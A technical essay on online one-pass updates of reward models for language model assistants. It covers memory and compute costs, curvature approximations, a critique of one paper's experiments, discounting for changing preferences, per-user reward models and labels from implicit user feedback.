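Most developers would save more by shrinking the reward model itself. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) describes the computation needed to run reward models as a growing concern, now that systems use them to choose among answers at inference time. Its models, which have as few as 400 million weights, perform about as well as models more than 175 times larger on preference tasks about reasoning and safety. Replacing an eight-billion-weight reward model with a 400-million-weight one saves about 15 billion operations per token, over 200 times the number needed for one head update.

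A full curvature matrix for updating every weight in an eight-billion-weight network would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries and fill about 256 million terabytes. Low-rank adaptation, which Pan uses in a variant called DoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. This sharply reduces training memory, but a full curvature matrix for even ten million trainable weights would take 400 terabytes.

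Even without the matrix, training all the weights takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the standard recipe stores each weight in two precisions, along with its gradient and two running averages. An eight-billion-weight model therefore needs 128 gigabytes to train, compared with 16 gigabytes to run. One gradient takes about six operations per weight and token, or 48 trillion for the 1,000-token comparison. Three conjugate gradient steps add three Hessian-vector products, each taking roughly twice as many operations as a gradient, which brings the total to about 340 trillion.

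These storage and compute requirements are all constant in the theoretical sense, since none grows with the number of comparisons. The same is true of a single pass of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which takes a small step against the gradient after each batch. The curvature matrix is included for accuracy, because the proof of Lemma 1 uses it to show that the estimate stays close to the true reward head.

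### Smaller summaries of the past

If the full matrix is too large, a developer can store an approximation. The smallest approximation keeps only the diagonal, which takes 16 kilobytes. The diagonal records how much evidence there is about each feature separately, but not how the features vary together.

That loss can make the learner overconfident. Suppose there are two features, H starts as the identity, and 100 comparisons all have z = (1, 1) and a slope of 0.25. Each vote gives information about the sum of the two weights but none about their difference. The true matrix has a curvature of 51 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1), while the diagonal approximation has 26 in both directions. For a new pair with z = (1, −1), which depends only on the difference, the correct value of √(zᵀH⁻¹z) is 1.41, but the diagonal approximation gives 0.28, so the confidence width would be about five times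 too small.

A low-rank approximation keeps the m directions with the most curvature and treats the rest as having only the starting curvature λ. In the two-feature example, one direction reproduces the matrix exactly. At d = 4,096, storing 64 directions takes about one megabyte. The approximation is conservative because ignoring evidence makes the widths too large and the steps in the ignored directions too long. Its weakness is that a direction that gains a little evidence from every comparison may never enter the top 64.

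Sketching bounds that loss. The frequent directions method keeps a table of m rows and adds each comparison as a new row. When the table is full, it rotates the rows to right angles and subtracts the squared length of the shortest from the squared length of each, which empties one row for the next comparison. The curvature lost in any direction is at most the total curvature added so far divided by m. If 10,000 comparisons each add 0.25, the total is 2,500, and a sketch with 64 rows loses at most 39 in any direction. A direction with a true curvature of 500 keeps at least 461, but one with a true curvature of 30 can be lost entirely. The sketch works well if the effective dimension is low, because most of the curvature then lies in a few directions.

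A replay buffer stores a fixed number of old comparisons, which the learner mixes into later updates. To keep the buffer representative, the learner can admit comparison t with probability n/t, where n is the buffer size, and delete a random older one to make room. Every comparison so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer. Alternatively, the buffer can hold only the newest comparisons. Dwaracherla and colleagues used such a window, of 3,200 comparisons, in their exploration experiment.

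Replay helps stop recent votes from overwriting older ones, particularly when updates change the whole network, but the proof of Lemma 1 no longer applies. The proof assumes that the learner predicts each label before seeing it, and the learner has already seen the replayed labels. The developer also has to add each comparison to the curvature matrix only once, because counting it ten times would shrink the confidence width along z by a factor of up to √10 with no new evidence.

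| What the learner keeps | Memory at d = 4,096 | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Full curvature matrix | 67 MB | Individual comparisons |
| Sketch with 64 rows | 1 MB | Weak evidence outside the main directions |
| Diagonal only | 16 KB | How features vary together |
| Buffer of 1,000 feature differences | 16 MB | Comparisons outside the buffer |
| Buffer of 1,000 comparisons as text | 4 MB | Comparisons outside the buffer, and a forward pass at each reuse |

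### The algorithm in the experiments

For their experiments with language models, Li and colleagues used none of these summaries. They replaced the curvature matrix with the Hessian of the newest loss plus a damping term:

λ_t I + the Hessian of ℓ_t, where λ_t = λ_0 · min{1, f(t/T)}.

The function f increases over time, for example linearly, and Li and colleagues set λ_0 to 0.8. They solve for the step with at most three conjugate gradient iterations and omit the projection. According to them, the growing damping substitutes for the accumulated curvature.

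The substitute has one number to represent the past, so it cannot record which directions the earlier comparisons covered. For a single comparison and a linear head, the solution has a simple form:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η e z / (λ_t + s‖z‖²).

The practical update is a gradient step along z with an adjusted length. In the earlier example with two features, the curvature matrix has diagonal entries of 100 and 1, and the new pair has z = (1, 1). If both weights start at zero, the exact update raises the first by 0.004 and the second by 0.40. With λ_t = 0.8 and the same step size of 1, the practical update raises both by 0.38.

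In the experiment on active collection, Li and colleagues trained on batches of eight comparisons, so the Hessian can distinguish up to eight directions within a batch, but these are lost at the next batch.

The damping also stops growing far too soon to approximate the true matrix. If feature differences have length 1 and votes are close to 50–50, each comparison adds 0.25 to the curvature in its own direction. Four comparisons of the same pair would take the curvature past 0.8, and the matrix would keep growing with every further vote.

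Early in training, the damping can be too weak to limit the effect of a surprising vote. Suppose f rises linearly from zero and training is a tenth complete, so that λ_t = 0.08. The model gives one answer a 99% chance, the feature difference is (1, 0.5), and the person picks the other answer. With a step size of 1, the prediction falls from 99% to 0.015%, compared with a fall to 95.6% when λ_t has reached 0.8. A smaller step size or averaging over a batch would make the first drop smaller, and practical training normally uses both.

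The schedule is also a problem for a live product because it depends on t/T, the fraction of training completed, and an assistant that learns for as long as people use it has no fixed T. The developer would have to choose an arbitrary T. Once training passed that point, the damping would stay at 0.8 and noisy votes would keep moving the estimate by similar amounts indefinitely.

Answer selection in the experiments also differs from the theory. In the second version of the paper, the learner samples several answers and ranks them by score instead of using confidence widths. For active collection, it takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. For deployment, it takes the highest-scoring answer and another from the top 1/q of scores, where q is a setting. With 64 samples and q = 4, for instance, the second answer would come from the top 16.

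The gap between two answers' scores is a poor substitute for a confidence width because it measures only how much they differ along θ, one of 4,096 directions. Two answers with equal scores may differ greatly in directions that no comparison has covered, and ranking by score would not lead the learner to show them together.

Lemma 1 no longer applies after these changes, because its proof requires the accumulated matrix, the projection and a much larger λ. The regret bound and the bound for active collection also require selection by confidence width. The bound for given comparisons requires a policy chosen pessimistically from the confidence set, which the practical algorithm does not compute. The experiments therefore test a fast heuristic inspired by the theory, and their results neither confirm nor contradict the guarantees. The heuristic does keep storage and compute constant per update.

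### Accuracy and training time

Li and colleagues tested the heuristic on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They appear to have trained only the reward head in the main runs. They do not say so directly, but in an appendix they describe a separate experiment as updating all parameters "instead of only the final layer".

Most of the comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. OpenAI's GPT-4 had graded the answers for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. For each prompt, the "preferred" answer was the one with the highest overall grade, and the other was chosen at random from the remaining three. The labels are therefore one AI model's judgments, and the randomly chosen answer is often clearly worse than the preferred one. Users of a deployed system would more often have to choose between two good answers,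 where votes are noisier.

In the first experiment, the learner received 30,000 randomly chosen comparisons. The one-pass method reached a lower loss faster than the refitting baseline and was more accurate on new comparisons. This held for both language models on UltraFeedback and for Llama on Mixture2, a collection of several preference datasets.

The baseline used stochastic gradient descent. A fully converged refit has the lowest possible total loss on its training data, so if a one-pass method ends with a lower training loss, the baseline had not converged. The experiment therefore compares how quickly two optimizers reduce the loss, and using curvature seems to help.

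A further test with Adam, a widely used optimizer, supports this reading. When Li and colleagues combined both methods with Adam, the one-pass method still did better, but by less. Adam tracks the typical size of each weight's gradient and takes smaller steps where gradients are large, much as a diagonal curvature matrix would. Li and colleagues likewise suggest that Adam already supplies some of the second-order information that gives their method its advantage.

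The second experiment limited each method to 6,400 comparisons, chosen either at random or by how informative they seemed. The table gives total training time and accuracy on held-out comparisons.

| Method | Llama: accuracy | Llama: time | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting, random selection | 69.51 ± 0.5% | 4,876 s | 67.36 ± 0.5% | 4,653 s |
| Refitting, active selection | 69.82 ± 0.4% | 4,982 s | 67.25 ± 0.4% | 4,701 s |
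| One-pass, random selection | 68.97 ± 0.6% | 1,456 s | 66.80 ± 0.5% | 1,312 s |
| One-pass, active selection | 70.43 ± 0.3% | 1,489 s | 67.11 ± 0.5% | 1,325 s |

The one-pass method cut training time by 70% on Llama and 72% on Qwen without a clear loss of accuracy. On Llama, the one-pass method with active selection was the most accurate of the four, 0.6 percentage points ahead of active refitting. On Qwen, it was 0.1 points behind active refitting and 0.25 points behind refitting on random data. These differences are smaller than the reported variation or about as large.

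With random selection, where only the update differs, the one-pass method was about half a point less accurate than refitting on both models. Using each comparison only once could plausibly explain the difference, though it is also within the reported variation. Active selection raised the one-pass method's accuracy by 1.5 points on Llama, which more than made up the difference, and by 0.3 points on Qwen. It raised refitting's accuracy by 0.3 points on Llama and lowered it by 0.1 on Qwen. Li and colleagues conclude that their selection strategy beats random choice, but these results support that well for only one of the four pairings of method and model, the one-pass method on Llama.

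The selection method is also somewhat unclear. The rule for active collection takes the best and worst of several freshly sampled answers, but GPT-4 labeled only the two answers stored with each prompt, so the learner could only choose among existing pairs. The paper describes this as picking the most informative samples, without explaining how the rule for fresh answers applies to existing pairs.

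The time saved is weak evidence of how the two methods would compare over a long deployment. In theory, refitting after each of 6,400 comparisons takes about 170 million gradient evaluations, some 26,000 times as many as the one-pass update. In the measured runs, refitting took only 3.3 times as long on Llama and 3.5 times as long on Qwen. On stored features, all those evaluations would take 2.8 trillion operations, fewer than the language model needs to process a single 1,000-token comparison. The extra hour of refitting must therefore come from something other than the head's arithmetic, and repeated passes through the language model are a likely cause. A baseline that stored its features might have removed most of the time difference.

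### The deployment simulation

To imitate a live assistant, Li and colleagues split a set of UltraFeedback prompts into 20 chunks and processed them in order. The policy, Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B model, generated 64 answers using different random seeds, and a selection rule picked two to form a new preference pair. The researchers then used the new pairs to update both the reward model and the policy.

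Li and colleagues used a separate reward model with eight billion weights, OffsetBias, instead of people as the "oracle", the stand-in for true preferences. They report scoring the answers with both the learned reward model and the oracle, but do not state which one decided the winner of each new pair, though the oracle is the natural choice.

Their rule, which pairs the top answer with another high-scoring one, earned more cumulative reward than random, best-two and best-and-worst selection. This held for both language models, whether the learner refitted or used the one-pass update. The result supports showing two good answers that are not too similar. The rule as implemented uses scores rather than confidence widths, so we can't tell from this result what confidence widths would add.

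Li and colleagues also tested direct preference optimisation. After initial training on 400 samples, it did better than refitting with random selection but worse than the methods that used their selection rule. In another run, they updated every weight of a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B, and the one-pass method performed about as well as refitting. The heuristic can therefore train a whole network of one billion weights, but the theory does not cover this case because the features change with every update and the loss is no longer convex. The Hessian can then have negative curvature in some directions, which conjugate gradients cannot handle unless the damping is large enough to cancel it.

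The simulation leaves out much of what makes deployment difficult. Updates came after each chunk, so it did not test learning from one vote at a time. An oracle model also answers every question, makes no accidental choices, and has preferences that never change. Simulated feedback is common in this research for practical reasons. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), which Li and colleagues cite for the best-and-worst baseline, notes that live human feedback is usually infeasible for open-source groups with limited resources, and instead uses a preference model trained on public datasets.

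### What a developer loses without the comparisons

A reward head doesn't show which votes shaped it. If answers with flattering openings start to score too highly, a developer with an archive of past comparisons can search for the ones that favoured such answers and check who cast the votes. A developer who kept only θ and H can confirm the preference but can't trace its source.

Removing a vote is also difficult. In the earlier worked example, three people voted in turn on the same pair of answers, choosing the first, then the second, then the first. The final prediction was 57.9% for the first answer. Suppose the first vote turns out to come from an automated account. A learner that had seen only the other two votes would predict 50.2%. Subtracting the change that the first vote made at the time gives 46.1%, which overshoots because the later updates had already partly corrected for that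 vote.

With a record of the vote, the developer can remove its effect much more accurately. The developer subtracts the vote's contribution from the curvature matrix, computes the vote's gradient at the current θ, multiplies that gradient by the inverse of the reduced matrix, and adds the result to θ. In the example, this gives 49.8%, within half a percentage point of the right answer, without a refit. The record must include the feature difference, the label and the slope used in the update, all of which the one-pass learner discards.

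Regular snapshots partly protect against an attack. The developer can return to the last snapshot taken before it, but loses every honest vote since that snapshot. A year of daily snapshots of θ and H takes about 24 gigabytes, which is more than the feature differences of a million comparisons take.

Keeping old comparisons also lets a developer have better raters correct doubtful labels and then refit the model. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2025) cites an experiment by Shen and coauthors in which Llama-2-7B-Chat, trained on UltraFeedback or on Anthropic's comparisons, scored below 55% on a hard category of a reward model benchmark, where guessing would have given 50%. The paper attributes the result to noise in the labels. A one-pass learner discards each comparison after training on it, so only new votes can outweigh a wrong label.

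The developer can still measure accuracy without an archive by recording whether the model predicted each vote correctly before learning from it. The running average of these results is a fair test because each vote is new to the model when it makes the prediction. But each version of the model is tested on different prompts, so accuracy could fall because the model got worse or because the comparisons got harder.

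### When the features change

The largest loss comes when the developer replaces or retrains the network beneath the reward head. Each entry of θ weights one particular feature, so even if the new network computed the same 4,096 features in a different order, the old weights would produce meaningless scores. The rows and columns of H also correspond to particular features, so they would no longer match either.

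If the new features were an exact linear transformation of the old ones, φ_new = Rφ_old with an invertible matrix R, the developer could convert the reward head to (Rᵀ)⁻¹θ and the curvature matrix to RHRᵀ without changing any score or confidence width. Retraining a deep network generally does not produce an exact linear relationship. The developer could estimate the closest R by running a few tens of thousands of texts through both networks, but the converted θ and H would only be approximations, and Lemma 1 would not cover the error.

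Another option is to use the old reward model as a teacher. The developer runs both networks on a large set of prompts and answers and fits a new reward head to reproduce the old scores. This needs no votes, and the texts can be public. However, the new head also copies the old model's mistakes. This method also does not recover the curvature matrix, so the developer has to choose how much weight to give the inherited scores relative to new votes.

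Keeping an archive of texts and votes avoids these compromises. The developer runs the new network once on each stored comparison, then fits a new θ and builds a matching H. For a million comparisons of 1,000 tokens each, an eight-billion-weight model needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would take about 11 hours on a processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

The archive takes 4 gigabytes as text, so a developer with a data centre can run the one-pass update for speed and still keep the comparisons. If a device is too small to store them, a new network has to start from scratch or learn from the old model's scores.

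## Preferences that change over time and differ between users

An archive of comparisons lets a developer rebuild the reward model after changing its features. It helps less when people's preferences change, because the old votes record what users used to want. The guarantees for the one-pass update assume that a single reward head θ* describes every vote, which rules out both change over time and disagreement between people.

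### Why old votes keep their weight

The curvature matrix H_t only grows. In a direction that comparisons keep covering, the curvature after t votes is roughly proportional to t, so each new vote moves the estimate by an amount proportional to 1/t. These shrinking steps average out the noise when θ* is fixed, but when preferences change, they keep the estimate close to its old value.

Suppose users keep comparing the same two answers, which differ by 1 in a single feature. For the first 1,000 votes, the true reward difference is 1, so 73% of users prefer the first answer. The difference then drops to −1, and only 27% prefer it. If the curvature H starts at 1 and the step size is 1, H has reached about 200 when preferences change. The next vote for the second answer lowers the predicted preference for the first by only 0.07 percentage points. If the votes arrive in their average proportions,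 the model keeps ranking the first answer higher for about another 840 votes. A refit on all the data would take 1,000 votes to change the ranking, because it weighs old and new votes equally.

The confidence width does not reflect the change. Just after the flip, the width without its multiplier β_t is 1/√200, or about 0.07, while the estimated reward difference is wrong by 2. A selection rule that relies on this width would treat the question as settled and might stop showing the second answer, in which case the model would then never receive the votes that could correct it.

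A simulation in *PREFER* (2026), a paper on personalised review summaries, supports the same conclusion. The simulated user's interest shifted gradually from one aspect of a product to another, and both versions of the learner followed with a lag. The version that selected review evidence partly at random recovered better, apparently because it was not locked into its early choices.

### Discounting old votes

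The simplest remedy is to shrink the old curvature a little before adding each new vote. Lee and Oh (2026), in *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent*, add this step to the closed-form update. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the learner first computes

A_t = γH_t + (1 − γ)λI,

then takes the usual step with A_t in place of H_t, and finally sets

H_(t+1) = A_t + σ′(z_t·θ_(t+1)) z_t z_tᵀ.

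A vote that is k rounds old counts with weight γ^k. The discount also shrinks the starting curvature, so the term (1 − γ)λI is added to keep it at λ. The learner still stores only θ and H.

With γ = 0.99, a vote loses half its weight after 69 further votes, and the learner's memory is about 1/(1 − γ) = 100 votes long. In the example, the curvature levels off near 21 instead of reaching 200. The table shows the predicted preference for the first answer after the flip.

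| Votes after the flip | No discount | Discount of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 100 | 69% | 43% |
| 500 | 56% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 27% |

The discounted model changes its ranking after about 64 votes, but the discount also keeps its prediction noisy. While preferences are stable, the prediction is typically off by about 3 percentage points, however many votes arrive. Without the discount, the typical error is 1.4 points after 1,000 votes and 0.4 points after 10,000.

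A discount factor γ of 0.99 would be far too strong for a language model's reward head. If feature differences have length 1, each vote adds at most 0.25 to the total curvature, so votes can raise the discounted total by at most 25. That averages 0.006 per direction over 4,096 directions, and the learner would forget most directions before the next relevant comparison. Raising the average to 1 requires a γ of at least 0.99994, or a memory of about 16,000 votes.

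The discount also increases the computation needed for each update. Adding back a multiple of the identity changes every direction, so the Sherman–Morrison shortcut no longer works. Lee and Oh put the computation per round at order d³, which is still small compared with running the language model. A developer could instead divide the stored inverse by γ and not add back the multiple of the identity, but the uncertainty in unused directions would then grow without limit. After 1,000 votes at γ = 0.99, the confidence width in a direction that no comparison had involved would be about 150 times its starting value.

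Lee and Oh prove a confidence bound like Lemma 1, with an extra term that sums past shifts in θ*, discounted by their age. The inequality behind Lemma 1 covers all rounds at once and fails when older terms get less weight, so they prove a bound for each round separately and combine the failure probabilities, which adds a logarithmic term. The learner can't compute the term for past shifts, and their selection rule leaves it out, so the widths it uses are too narrow just after a change. The proof also assumes that θ* moves independently of the noise in the feedback, which may fail if the assistant's answers influence what people want.

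### Windows, restarts and detectors

With a sliding window, the learner refits on only the latest w comparisons. It has to store them so that it can remove each one when it gets too old. Lee and Oh give the usual window length as order T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million comparisons. At d = 4,096, the feature differences for those 10,000 comparisons take 164 megabytes, compared with 67 for the discounted matrix.

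In the example, a window of 200 votes has the same steady noise as the discount of 0.99. Its ranking changes after 100 votes, later than with the discount, but after 200 votes the old preference no longer affects it at all. At that point, the discounted model still predicts about 33%, while the true value is 27%.

A restart sets θ and H back to their starting values at regular intervals. A one-pass learner needs no stored comparisons for this, while a refitting learner stores every comparison since the last restart. Restarting also discards information about preferences that haven't changed. If preferences change just after a restart, the votes collected between the restart and the change continue to affect the estimate until the next restart.

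A change detector restarts the learner only when the learner's predictions get worse. The flip in the example is easy to detect because the response the model scores higher wins about 15 of 20 votes before the flip and about 5 of 20 after it, a far larger difference than chance would explain. A change that affects few prompts is much harder to detect. If the flip applies to only 5% of comparisons, accuracy falls from 73.1% to 70.8%, and distinguishing that drop from noise takes about 1,500 votes.

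### Regret when the best answer changes

Ordinary regret compares the learner with the best fixed option, so it can understate the learner's losses when preferences change. *ANACONDA* (2022), a paper on dueling bandits, gives an example in which one option is best for the first half of the rounds and another for the second. A learner that always picks one of them loses in half the rounds, yet has almost no ordinary regret. Dynamic regret instead compares the learner's choice in each round with the best option in that round.

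The bounds depend on how much θ* changes. For gradual drift, researchers measure this by the path length P_T, the total distance θ* moves over T rounds. For sudden changes, they use the number of changes, Γ_T. The flip in the example has a path length of 2 and counts as one change.

Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026) review a correction to this literature in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs*. For linear rewards, the original papers on windows, discounts and restarts all claimed regret of order d^(2/3) P_T^(1/3) T^(2/3), which would have matched the known lower bound. Their proofs shared a gap, and the repaired bound is d^(7/8) P_T^(1/4) T^(3/4). For discounting, Wang and colleagues use a simpler proof to lower the exponent of d to 3/4, and they extend the result to yes-or-no outcomes.

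The table gives the bounds for such outcomes, leaving out logarithmic factors. Its last row is for MASTER, an algorithm by Wei and Luo (2021) that runs a detector alongside an ordinary bandit algorithm.

| Method | Memory | Gradual drift | Sudden changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount, one-pass updates | Constant | √κ d^(3/4) P_T^(1/4) T^(3/4) | κ^(1/3) d^(2/3) Γ_T^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
| Discount, refits | Grows with t | √κ d^(3/4) P_T^(1/4) T^(3/4) | d^(2/3) Γ_T^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
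| Detection and restarts | Grows with t | κ d P_T^(1/3) T^(2/3) | κ d √(Γ_T T) |

For gradual drift, the one-pass method has the same bound as refitting. For sudden changes, its bound is larger by a factor of κ^(1/3), which is about 2 when κ is 9.5. Detection has the best dependence on T and is the only one of the three that doesn't need to know the amount of change in advance. However, its proof requires the same set of options in every round, and an assistant's drafts are new each time.

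At 4,096 features, none of these bounds gives a useful guarantee. The losses are differences in probability, so they can't exceed 1 per round. With κ = 9.5, and ignoring constants, the one-pass bound for sudden changes falls below 1 per round only with at least 160 million votes per change. The detection bound scales better with T, but it is smaller than the one-pass bound only beyond about 140 billion votes per change.

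The recommended discount reflects the same difficulty. For a million votes and 12 evenly spaced changes in preferences, Lee and Oh's formula gives a memory of about 410,000 votes, almost five times the interval between changes. The memory is this long because there are so many features to learn, and including more votes reduces noise even though some are outdated.

The one-pass discount does well on small problems. Lee and Oh ran 5,000 rounds with 5 features and 30 options, and θ* either rotated slowly or reversed its sign halfway through. Their algorithm had lower regret than every other method in every setting, including methods that refit. MASTER's regret grew almost in proportion to time, but its guarantee does not cover options that change every round, as they did here.

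These results concern a learner that picks one option at a time. The confidence bound should also hold for comparisons if the difference between two options' features replaces the features of a single option, but the regret theorem would need a rule for choosing pairs. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, study pairs chosen from K fixed options without features. They prove regret of order √(SKT) over T rounds with S effective switches in preference, and a matching lower bound. With 16 options, 12 switches and a million rounds, that is about 0.014 per round. The algorithm needs a fixed set of options, so a product could use it to choose among 16 answer styles but not to rank freshly written answers.

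### Discounting in language model training

The best evidence on drift in language models comes from offline training. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, modify direct preference optimisation by weighting each comparison in the loss by γ^k, where k is the number of time steps between that comparison and the latest ones. They keep all the data, so their method suits a company that retrains periodically.

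Researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on datasets with artificial drift over 100 time steps. In one dataset, survey opinions shifted gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, which gives a memory of about 20 steps, the model predicted current preferences with over 60% accuracy, compared with around 55% for ordinary training. Adding the time step to the prompt did not meaningfully improve accuracy, so the model did not learn the change from time steps alone.

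In other datasets, preferences switched abruptly from one automatic scorer to another. Discounting was up to 20 percentage points more accurate when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels. Son and colleagues report that the two methods performed about equally well when the switch reversed 70% or fewer. Discounting also performed no worse when preferences were stable. A real change in taste would rarely reverse 70% of all comparisons, so the experiments don't show how much a typical product would gain.

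Meta's experience with its AI characters also suggests caution about discarding old comparisons. Adding new comparisons to the old ones was enough in that case, and dropping the old ones would have removed useful data.

### Forgetting only what has changed

Discounts, windows and restarts forget everything at the same rate, but a user who starts to want longer answers probably still wants correct ones. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes forgetting only in the directions where the model has just made a surprisingly large error.

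PEARL predicts a user's rating of an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a small neural network of about 100,000 weights. It keeps the inverse P of a curvature matrix over the network's last 128 features, along with a running average ε_u of the prediction error for each user u. After each rating it shrinks P along the answer's feature vector g, as the Sherman–Morrison formula does. If the error exceeds ε_u, and ε_u itself is above 0.05, it then adds uncertainty back:

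P ← P + η × (error)² × ggᵀ.

A cap stops the uncertainty from rising above its starting level. Suppose one feature measures length and another measures formality, and both have a curvature of 100. With η = 0.01, an error of 0.8 on an answer that varies only in length lowers the curvature for length to about 61 and leaves the curvature for formality at 100. A uniform discount would lower both.

The running average ε_u also controls exploration. PEARL picks the answer with the highest predicted rating plus a bonus proportional to ε_u and to the answer's uncertainty, so it explores little for users whose ratings it predicts well. PEARL uses P only for this bonus and updates the network by ordinary gradient training on up to 2,000 recent ratings. In the one-pass update, the same change to the curvature matrix would also make the updates to θ larger, but the paper doesn't test that combination.

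The test data came from PRISM, in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. To simulate drift, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy trained the model on half of each user's data and then inverted the ratings of some users. The table shows the average reward after ten passes through the remaining data, with the ratings of half the users inverted.

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Best available answer every time | 0.875 |
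| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Restart when the average error is high | 0.621 |
| PEARL without forgetting | 0.616 |
| Discount of 0.999 | 0.614 |
| Online updates without exploration | 0.601 |
| Discount of 0.99 | 0.581 |
| Window of 1,000 | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |

Selective forgetting added 0.025 to the score, while neither discount improved on not forgetting at all. With stable preferences, where exploration wasn't needed, PEARL scored 0.681, almost the same as the 0.684 it scored without exploration.

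The ten passes weaken the case for using PEARL in a live product, where each interaction happens once. After a single pass, PEARL was 0.013 behind the method without exploration when a quarter of users had changed, and not significantly different from it when half had. It was clearly ahead, by 0.047, only when three quarters had changed. Inverting all of a user's ratings is also a poor model of the partial change PEARL is meant to handle.

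The regret bound assumes well-behaved rating noise, calibrated uncertainty estimates, an error average that settles when preferences are stable, and a limit on the total change. Under these assumptions, exploration regret comes only from users whose preferences shifted. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy apply the bound to 750 such users with about 33 interactions each and get a maximum regret of roughly 215 per user. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, no user can lose more than about 33, so the bound gives no information at this scale.

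PEARL would also need a different trigger for comparisons. If a well-calibrated model predicts a 73% preference, its average error on yes-or-no votes is 0.39, and every vote for the less popular answer has an error of 0.73. The current rule would treat over a quarter of normal votes as surprises. The paper leaves binary feedback to future work.

### One reward head for people who disagree

Votes can shift because the mix of users changes, even if no user's preferences do. Suppose the first of two answers has a reward 3 higher than the second for 60% of users, and 3 lower for the other 40%. Each group picks its favourite 95% of the time, so the first answer wins 59% of all votes. If the second group grows to 60% of users, the first answer wins only 41%, and a discounted learner would follow the new majority.

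Fitting a single θ to the first population gives a reward difference of about 0.37, a mild preference that no user holds. The model ranks the first answer higher every time, so 40% of users get the answer they like less. More votes only shrink the confidence width around this average. If minority users vote twice as often as majority users, the ranking reverses, because the fit counts votes rather than users.

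Votes also record strength of preference poorly. Suppose 70% of users slightly prefer the first answer, with a reward difference of 1, and 30% strongly prefer the second, with a difference of 5. The first answer wins 51% of the votes, so the model ranks it higher, but the second has an average reward across users that is 0.8 higher.

Disagreement of this kind is common in real ratings. In PRISM, one person could give an answer 85 out of 100 and another could give the same answer 40. Users' average ratings had a standard deviation above 13 even for the language model they agreed on most.

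### A reward model for each user

The most direct solution is to give each user a separate reward head and curvature matrix. At d = 4,096, each matrix takes 67 megabytes, so a million users would need 67 terabytes. A developer could avoid most of this storage by keeping each user's few feature differences instead. Lack of data is a larger problem, because a user who votes 100 times provides information about at most 100 of the 4,096 directions.

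Low-rank reward models share most of the learning. The developer trains k reward components v_1, …, v_k on everyone's comparisons and gives each user k weights:

θ_u = w_(u,1) v_1 + … + w_(u,k) v_k.

One component might score detail and another warmth. Once the components are fixed, the only relevant features of an answer are its k component scores, so the one-pass update can learn w_u with a k by k matrix. With k = 10, the weights and matrix take 440 bytes per user, or 440 megabytes for a million users. A discount of 0.99 also becomes reasonable, because the limited total curvature it allows is spread over 10 directions instead of 4,096.

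With so few weights, a few votes can be enough to learn a user's preference. For example, the two groups above might differ on a single component whose scores for the two answers are 3 apart. With an initial weight of 0, an initial curvature of 1 and a step size of 1, one vote from a user in either group moves the prediction for that user from 50% to 80%, and a second vote for the same answer raises it to 86%. The shared head would stay near 59% for everyone.

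*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) introduces PReF and tests it on two datasets, PRISM and Attributes. With fewer than 10 answers from a user, PReF improved on a single shared reward model by 10–15% in AUC-ROC, a measure of how well scores separate preferred from rejected responses. Responses chosen with PReF also beat the original model's responses more often than those chosen with the shared reward model did, by about 10% on PRISM and more than 25% on Attributes. A separate reward model for each user performed poorly because it could not learn from other users' preferences.

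*LoRe* (2025), another low-rank method, reports that it adapts to unseen users better than its baselines and that its performance does not degrade as the number of users grows. It leaves online learning with deliberate exploration to future work. Both methods rely on their components to learn quickly. If a new user cares about something that none of the components measures, no choice of weights can represent it, and the developer has to retrain the components on a wider group of users.

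Clustering users is a coarser way to share data. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025), a thesis, gives the first dueling-bandit algorithms that group users with similar preferences and pool their votes. Their regret bounds improve as the average cluster gets larger. Storing a full curvature matrix for each of twenty clusters would take only 1.3 gigabytes. However, users in the same cluster may still disagree.

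A reward model can also adapt without changing any weights. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a model that infers a person's reward function from examples of their choices placed in its input. This avoids training a new reward model for each new group or change in taste. The paper adds response times to the input and proves that, with them, the model can identify the reward parameters of people it has not seen before. A live product could easily record response times, though a slow choice may only mean that the user was reading a long answer.

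## What feedback from real users does to the reward model

The guarantees for the one-pass update assume that every round ends with an honest vote between two answers, but most users of a live product never cast such a vote. They often do nothing, and occasionally click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, ask for another answer, edit the text, accept a line of code or complain in their next message. A developer can turn each of these reactions into a label for the logistic loss, but the labels then depend on who reacts and why, as well as on which answer is better.

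### Turning reactions into labels

A thumbs-up concerns a single answer, so there is no feature difference to put into the loss. The developer can use the answer's own features instead and add a constant b for how often people react at all:

P(positive reaction) = σ(φ(x, a)·θ + b).

The one-pass update still works if the developer appends a 1 to the feature vector, which makes b one more weight. The table shows how the common reactions can enter the loss.

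| Reaction | Label | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb or emoji | 1 or 0 for one answer | Few people click, and an answer's tone affects who does |
| Regeneration | A comparison, if the user then keeps one version | Users see a second version mainly when the first disappointed them |
| Edit | A comparison that the edited text wins | Only users who can fix the answer edit it |
| Accepted code | 1 if accepted, 0 if rejected | Suggestions that the system held back get no label |
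| Follow-up message | 0 for the previous answer if the user sounds dissatisfied | Dissatisfied users who leave send no message |
| Silence | 0, or no label | Most satisfied users are silent too |

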